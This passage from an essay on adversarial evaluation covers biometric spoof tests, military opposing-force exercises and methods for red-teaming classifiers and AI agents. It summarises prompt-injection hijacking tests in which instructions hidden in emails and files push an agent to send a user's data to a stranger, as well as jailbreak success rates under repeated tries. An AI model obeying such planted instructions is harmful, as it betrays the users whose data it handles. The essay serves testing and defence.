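| Photograph on a screen | 300 | 3 | 1% |
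| Paper mask | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| All attempts together | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

The system missed every silicone mask, which the average miss rate of 5.6% does not show. Similarly, the airport scanner's 95% hit rate did not show that one way of packing always got through. The average miss rate also depends on how many fakes of each kind the laboratory presented. If it had presented 5,000 photographs instead of 500 and the system had stopped them all, the average would have fallen to 1%, but the system would be no safer.

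Reporting the worst rate gives the score against an opponent who knows which fake works best. Separating cheap fakes from expensive ones lets a buyer consider what an attack would cost. A phone owner may not care that a film studio could make a mask that unlocks the phone, but a printed photograph shouldn't unlock it.

Real systems tend to be much better at stopping some fakes than others. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 82 programs that look for fakes in ordinary face images. Some developers' programs were good at detecting two or three of the nine kinds of fake in the tests, but none could detect all nine.

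The main weakness of the worst-kind score is that it covers only the kinds of fake the laboratory tried. If the testers in the example hadn't thought of silicone masks, they would have reported a worst rate of 2%. The standard specifies how to report results, but it can't ensure that testers are inventive. A system that passes may also fail against a fake that somebody develops the following year.

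Small samples can also make the worst miss rate look too high or too low. If none of 150 fakes passes, the true miss rate could still be about 2%. Trying many kinds of fake a few times each can make the worst rate look too high. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 kinds 20 times each, and every kind has a true miss rate of 5%. There is about a 79% chance that at least one kind will show a miss rate of 15% or more by luck. Testers can check whether the high rate was a fluke by repeating the test on the apparent worst kind with new attempts.

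The standard also covers only fakes that an opponent shows to the sensor. Someone logging in to a bank from home may be able to replace the camera's signal with a deepfake video, which is called an injection attack. A European technical specification for testing against such attacks, CEN/TS 18099, appeared in 2024. An older certificate for presentation attacks is not evidence of whether a system resists injection attacks.

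### An opposing force that is free to win

Armies can assign an entire unit to act as the opponent. At the US Army's National Training Center in the Californian desert, a resident regiment plays the enemy against visiting brigades. Its soldiers know the ground, fight there all year, and are allowed to win, which they often do. Laser equipment records simulated hits, and afterwards both sides discuss what happened. The visitors can learn a lot from losing, but a defeat by such an experienced opponent doesn't show that they would lose a war.

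Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, led to a public dispute over the opposing side's freedom to act. The exercise cost about $250 million, involved about 13,500 people, and combined live troops with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf. The Blue side, which represented the United States, expected to listen to Red's radio traffic, so Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier. He then attacked with missiles and swarms of small boats and sank 16 of Blue's simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier.

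The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. Van Riper later said that they also ordered Red to reveal the positions of some of its forces and told it not to fire at aircraft bringing Blue's troops ashore. He stopped commanding Red partway through and accused the organisers of scripting the result.

The organisers had a reasonable case for restoring the ships. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was better to revive the losing side and get nearly two more weeks of experiments than to send everyone home. Thousands of live troops were also on a schedule. Officers said that peacetime shipping rules had forced Blue's fleet closer to shore than it would have been in a war.

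Those arguments justify continuing the exercise, but Blue's eventual victory still isn't evidence that its methods worked. Joint Forces Command, which organised the event, conceded in its final report that the controllers had restricted Red to the point where the end state was scripted. It could have reported the two results separately. Blue first lost heavily to an opponent with considerable freedom, under somewhat artificial conditions, and then practised landing against an opponent who wasn't allowed to stop it.

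Red's early success is also limited evidence, because it came from one simulated battle in which Red had an unusually imaginative commander. It showed that this kind of attack deserved further study, but not that small boats would sink 16 ships in a real war.

### Who tests the Pentagon's AI?

On paper, US rules require something close to an adaptive test of AI weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires tests to show that such weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take practical countermeasures. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Federal law also requires operational tests before a major weapon programme goes into full production, but a small software project may not count as a major programme.

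The rules set no standard for how hard the opposing side has to try. A tester could meet a general requirement for countermeasures with one camouflage net, or by giving a red team the software and a month to defeat it. How thorough the test is depends largely on staff, money and the tester's independence.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found duplicated and unnecessary work, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Critics in Congress objected that the office had found serious faults in weapons before troops had to rely on them. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Hegseth told the department to adopt new models faster and listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles.

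The office's table of missile-defence tests for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 lists 22 events, of which the office observed 5. It observed 3 of the 14 events from October to May, before the cuts could have had much effect, and 2 of the 8 from June to September, so the share didn't fall. However, both of the later events it observed were computer simulations, while two of the earlier three were flight tests. These numbers are far too small to measure the effect of the cuts, and they aren't evidence about tests of AI.

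The office also had problems that began before the cuts and that a larger staff wouldn't have solved. In December 2024 it rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because the agency lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency had stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole defence system during the previous fiscal year, and the office says it can't fully assess the system without one. The office also had no access to the Army's data on how Patriot air defences had performed in Ukraine.

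### Secrecy, cost and small samples

Software testers can avoid many of the limits of physical tests. To be 95% confident that a defence stops at least 90% of a certain kind of attack, a tester needs 29 successes in a row, if the attempts are independent. For missile interceptors at $250 million a test, that would cost more than $7 billion and, at the past rate of 20 tests in 25 years, take about 36 years. Showing that the defence stops at least 99% would take 299 successes in a row, which would cost about $75 billion for interceptors, while a software tester can make that many attempts in minutes.

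A large number of attempts can give false confidence if they cover few kinds of deception. Alecci and colleagues sent 600,000 queries to image-moderation services but tested only seven kinds of edit. Even a million tries with one kind of fake give little evidence about the next kind, which is why the biometric standard keeps the kinds separate. The 20 intercept tests have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because more tests with bright decoys wouldn't show whether the interceptor could handle realistic ones.

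Opponents also benefit when they can easily try again. If a website's filter has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The same detection rate would be excellent at an airport, where few smugglers get a second try.

North Korea can't practise against American interceptors, so keeping the interceptors' weaknesses secret may protect them for years. Anyone with an account can practise against a public AI system, and may learn more about its weaknesses than the company's testers have published. Hiding the defence is therefore less useful for software, but hiding the test cases is still worthwhile, because engineers who know them can tune a system to pass, just as screeners learned to recognise the test bag.

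## How should an evaluation with a strategic opponent be built and reported?

The result "no attack succeeded" can come from very different tests. A team of experts may have spent six months attacking a system with full access to its plans, or one engineer may have spent an afternoon replaying last year's attacks. Testers can make the result informative by setting the terms of the test step by step, mostly before the first attack.

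### Write the threat model first

A claim such as "the filter is robust" is hard to refute, because the filter's maker can call any successful attack unrealistic. A better claim is that the filter catches at least 90% of spam from a sender who can change any word, see whether each message arrives, and send 1,000 trial messages. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities so that claims can be refuted. The claim should also set a maximum false-alarm rate, because a filter that blocked every message would catch all the spam.

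Testers must also choose between a narrow limit on the attacker's changes, such as 8/255 for each colour value, and a broad one, such as any change that leaves a truck able to drive. Carlini and colleagues defend narrow limits partly because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That inference is less clear for attackers who can't edit the image itself. A buyer usually learns more from a test with a broad limit, even though the result is less exact.

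Carlini and colleagues suggest that the defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and the attacker can't work it out from the system's answers. A random choice that the system makes afresh for each case meets both conditions. A fixed number that the system adds to every score doesn't, because an attacker can find the number and subtract it.

### Freeze the defence before the attack starts

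Before the red team attacks, engineers should record the classifier's version, its threshold and what human reviewers do with its alarms. If they patch each gap as the red team finds it, the final success rate won't describe any single version of the classifier. If the system updates itself or blocks suspicious accounts, engineers should leave those features on but keep the rules that govern them fixed during the test.

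Freezing the defence lets attackers design around it, which can change the result greatly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an AI agent built on a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude. CAISI staff hid instructions in emails and files to make the agent do something harmful, such as sending a user's data to a stranger. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack worked in 11% of attempts. CAISI and British colleagues then designed new attacks for this model, and the strongest worked in 81%. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the higher figure doesn't come from tuning the attacks to the test cases.

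### Decide what the attacker sees and how often it may try

Testers can run an evaluation with both an attacker who has a full copy of the classifier and one who knows less. Comparing the results shows how much protection secrecy provides. Nasr and colleagues did this with MELON, a defence against planted instructions. Their automated search got past MELON in 76% of cases without knowing how it worked and in 95% with the full design, so keeping the design secret prevented only about a fifth of the attacks.

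The number of tries an attacker gets can matter even more. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another. Attacks succeeded in 0–1% of contests when they scored only the first round, but in 7.9–16.8% when the attacker had up to 15 rounds.

The threat model should determine how many tries the opponent gets, since a smuggler may get one and a spammer thousands. If the opponent needs only computing time to try again, testers should allow many tries. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day's work on ordinary hardware can break it. Testers should also record the opponent's success rate for each number of tries, so that buyers can find the figure that fits the opponents they face.

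### Choose the attackers

Specialists are usually the best attackers against an unusual defence. Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper for reasons the defence might fail, then built their attacks around those reasons. Few people can do this well, and it takes time. The defence's designers should also try to break it because they know its weak points, but they have the most to lose if they succeed.

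A paid crowd or an open competition produces a wider range of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and beat every model at least once. But pay or prizes can steer people towards easy successes. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 people to write text that would fool a hate-speech classifier. Some reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group it named, until the researchers banned the practice.

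Optimisers, programs that search automatically for inputs the classifier gets wrong, can make many attempts with little effort and repeat them exactly. However, they search only within the range someone has specified, and their success depends on their settings. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained attackers against software that controls simulated robots. The settings that worked best against one controller often failed against another, so the researchers used 2,328 attackers per controller instead of the usual 30 to 200. On a subset of the cases that Nasr and colleagues studied, automated search succeeded in 69% and human attackers succeeded in all of them. That comparison favours the humans because it pools the successes of a large group.

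AI agents can do some of the specialists' work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to read a published image defence and write a program to break it. One agent broke 75% of the defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in their original research code. The best agent on the research code broke 21%. These figures are from March 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the two best agents turned 157 and 120 software flaws into working attacks within a two-hour limit when standard protections were off, and some attacks still worked with protections on. This is only indirect evidence, because attacking software is a different task from fooling a classifier. Testers also have to check that an agent isn't refusing the task, as GPT-5.5 mostly did when Jian and colleagues asked it to rewrite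 forbidden posts.

It makes sense to start with the cheapest attackers, because if they break the defence, no specialist is needed. If they fail, the testers can move on to agents, crowds and specialists, and count a case as broken if any attacker succeeds.

### Check that the evasion still serves the attacker

An evasion should count only if the attacker still gets what they wanted. For example, a disguised truck must still drive, and a disguised threat must still be understandable. Someone other than the attacker should check this. In the later rounds of the hate-speech project, three to five other people checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier, and experts settled disputes.

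An automatic judge is faster, but its mistakes can distort comparisons. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula

measured success = *h* × true success + *f* × (1 − true success)

where *h* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the results for both. If *h* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the first system, its measured rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the second, its measured rate is 60%. The second system looks worse only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system separately.

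The test cases also have to be requests that the rules forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the rules allowed. Counting answers to those two as safety failures would make a model look less safe than it is.

### Let the defender respond

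A single round measures how well the defence works against a new trick, but not how quickly the defender can recover. To measure recovery, engineers have to retrain the classifier on the successful attacks and let the attackers try again.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform for this kind of repeated contest. People write examples to fool a language classifier, other people check the examples, and engineers train the next version on them. Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds of about 10,000 entries each. The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

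The writers were also getting better, so the classifier could have improved even if the last two figures didn't show it. But on a fixed set of entries from the fourth round, the last version's F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the version before it, so the last round of retraining had added little.

The first retraining made the classifier wrongly flag more harmless sentences. On a separate test, the second version caught 91% of hateful sentences but wrongly flagged 33% of harmless ones. The final version caught 95% and wrongly flagged 7%. Testers who had recorded only the misses would not have noticed the second version's false positives.

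Vidgen and colleagues also learned to keep some writers, as well as some entries, out of the training data. Their classifier did well on new entries from writers whose earlier work it had trained on, but its score dropped substantially on entries from unfamiliar writers. A second round with the same red team can therefore overstate how much the classifier has recovered, so some of the attackers in that round should be new.

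The test should keep examples from earlier rounds, because a classifier may forget how to detect one trick while learning to detect another. It should also keep ordinary cases. Kiela and colleagues cite a study in which question-answering models trained only on adversarial examples got worse at ordinary questions, while training on both kinds avoided this loss.

### Keep testing after deployment

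Testers should repeat the contest when engineers change the classifier, when somebody discovers a new trick, and at regular intervals. They can start with stored attacks, but these are only a first check, as the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests shows. In the agent competition, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common, so the stored set should include attacks on the strongest systems available.

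Someone also has to look for hostile cases that the classifier cleared, because operators may never hear about them. A simple method is to closely examine a random sample of cleared cases. If 1 in 1,000 cleared cases is hostile, reviewers need to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting known hostile cases takes less work, but it tests the classifier only against tricks that the testers thought of.

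### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and they all fail. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, because at that rate 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. The bound applies only to those attackers and the methods they used, and a more skilful team might succeed half the time.

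If each try has a 1% chance of success, 200 independent tries have about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). So a team that has failed 300 times in a row could still be likely to succeed within its next 200 tries.

Both results depend on the attempts being independent, and real attempts often aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 ideas with ten variants each. If the variants of an idea always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. For partial dependence, statisticians often use

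effective number of attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of attempts, *m* is the number of variants per idea and *r* is the correlation between them. With *r* = 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 55, and the bound is roughly 5%.

Dependence can move the 87% in either direction. The table shows an attacker who makes 200 tries against one randomly chosen target.

| How success arises | Chance of at least one success |
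|---|---|
| Every try has an independent 1% chance | 87% |
| 1 target in 10 falls to 10% of tries, and the rest never fall | 10% |
| 1 target in 100 always falls, and the rest never fall | 1% |
| The attacker learns, so the chance is 1% for the first 100 tries and 5% for the next 100 | 99.8% |

In each of the first three rows, a single try succeeds 1% of the time on average, so a test with one try per target wouldn't distinguish them. If the attacker can switch to a new random target for every try, the chance of at least one success is 87% in all three. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives separate formulas for new targets and repeated tries at one target.

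CAISI's agent tests show how differences in difficulty between targets affect the success of repeated attacks. Attacks on five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If each independent try had had a 57% chance on every task, the average would have been almost 100%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this kind of gap in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Repeated tries quickly overcome the easier targets, and the average then depends mostly on the few where each try is very unlikely to succeed.

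### What to report instead of one accuracy

The results of an adversarial test should include:

- misses and false alarms for each kind of deception, with the number of attempts
- the worst rate of each error, as laboratories report for fake fingerprints
- the success rate after different numbers of tries, hours or dollars
- what an attack costs the opponent and what the error costs the defender
- how long the defender took to recover from a new trick, and the false-alarm rate afterwards.

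A report should state what each success rate is a percentage of. Suppose two disguises each hide 30 of 100 trucks, and 10 trucks are hidden by both. Each disguise succeeds 30% of the time, but an opponent who can pick the better disguise for each truck will hide 50. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting the cases in which at least one attack worked.

Any comparison of attacks has to give each one the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways to make a language model answer forbidden requests. The first method got 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the second got only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try produces at least one success 98% of the time. In their own experiment, repeating each plain request 50 times succeeded for 83% of requests,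 close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 specialised methods. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a complicated attack should at least beat repetition.

### An invented vehicle recogniser

Lookout is a fictional program that flags military trucks in drone video, and all the figures in this example are invented. Its maker advertises one benchmark result: "Catches 96% of military trucks, with 2% false alarms." A buyer arranges an adversarial test on a training ground, with 300 drone passes for each kind of deception.

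| Deception | Error | Passes with the error | Rate | Cost to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (military truck) | Miss | 12 | 4% | None |
| Mud and branches | Miss | 27 | 9% | $20 |
| Painted stripes | Miss | 66 | 22% | $150 |
| Canvas cover | Miss | 183 | 61% | $400 |
| None (civilian lorry) | False alarm | 6 | 2% | None |
| Truck outline painted on the ground | False alarm | 0 | 0% | $50 |
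| Plywood decoy | False alarm | 126 | 42% | $900 |
| Heated inflatable decoy | False alarm | 231 | 77% | $2,500 |

The next table sets the rest of the results beside the benchmark line.

| | Benchmark line | Adversarial report |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | None | A crew with $500 and two hours per truck, or $2,500 per decoy, that learns only whether Lookout raised an alarm |
| Misses | 4% | 4% without deception, 61% at worst |
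| False alarms | 2% | 2% without deception, 77% at worst |
| Attacker effort | Not measured | 14% of passes missed with the first cover, 38% with the best of 5, 61% with the best of 20, and no improvement after 20 more |
| Cost of a false alarm | Not measured | $300 to send a second drone |
| Recovery | Not measured | 9 days to retrain, after which Lookout missed the cover on 11% of passes but flagged 7% of civilian lorries |
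| Second round | Not measured | 6 days for the red team to find a cover that Lookout missed on 44% of passes |

The benchmark line is accurate, since the test found the same error rates when nobody was trying to deceive Lookout. The testers rejected a tall cover because it blew off at 50 kilometres an hour, even though Lookout had missed it on 80% of passes.

The zero for painted outlines is weaker evidence than it looks. The red team painted ten designs and flew over each 30 times. If Lookout always responds to a given design in the same way, the 300 flights count as only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

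The inflatable decoy has the highest false-alarm rate, but the plywood one is better value for the opponent. An inflatable costs the defender an average of $231 per pass in second drones, and a plywood decoy costs $126. Because the plywood decoy is cheaper, it costs the defender more than its own price after 8 passes, compared with 11 for the inflatable.

Lookout's biggest problem is that it recovers slowly. If both sides kept up the same pace, the opponent would have a working cover for 9 days out of every 15. Retraining also raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 7%. With 5,000 civilian lorries a day, that adds 250 false alarms, which cost $75,000 a day to check. The buyer might still use Lookout to choose which video an analyst watches first, but shouldn't treat an unflagged road as empty.

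### Cost, secrecy and comparison

A test like this costs much more than a benchmark. Kiela and colleagues report that a checked example cost about $1 in one adversarial language dataset, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in two ordinary ones. The cost also rises as classifiers improve, because fewer attempts succeed. If each attempt costs $0.20, a successful example costs $0.40 when half the attempts work and $2 when one in ten does. Buyers can save money by stopping as soon as a cheap attack breaks the defence, and by reserving the full procedure for systems whose errors are serious. Kiela and colleagues also hope that adversarial test sets will stay useful for longer, which would offset some of the cost.

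Publishing the results may help attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that others could misuse their methods, but argue that secrecy would leave people relying on defences that don't work. Testers can reduce the risk by giving the defender full details immediately and publishing only the kinds of deception, error rates and costs until the defender has had time to respond. Attackers could still learn from this which kind of attack to try. When the weakness is hard to fix and opponents are unlikely to find it themselves, as with some military systems, testers have good reason to show the results only to the people who buy, operate and oversee the system.

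Tailored attacks also make systems harder to compare. If one red team breaks system A in 40% of attempts and another breaks system B in 20%, B may be stronger or its attackers may be weaker. Using the same fixed attacks on both systems removes the difference between attackers, but favours a system whose designers prepared for those attacks. The best compromise is to report one result for a shared set of attacks and another for new attacks that the same team develops against each system with the same budget. Kiela and colleagues point out that machine-translation contests already change their test sets from year to year, and researchers accept that scores from different years aren't comparable.

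### How much does a failed attack prove?

A failed attack is evidence for the defence only if the attack was sound. Testers can look for the warning signs that exposed weak attacks on image defences. They can also follow Carlini and colleagues in checking that the attack works on a similar system without the defence.

A red team's failure to break a defence is stronger evidence of security when the team is more skilled. Suppose that before the test a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a defence can resist every attack the threat model allows. If the red team would break 90% of weaker defences, its failure raises that chance to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. If it would break only 30% of them, the chance rises to 26%. Testers can estimate the team's skill by giving it copies of the system with known weaknesses and counting how many it finds.
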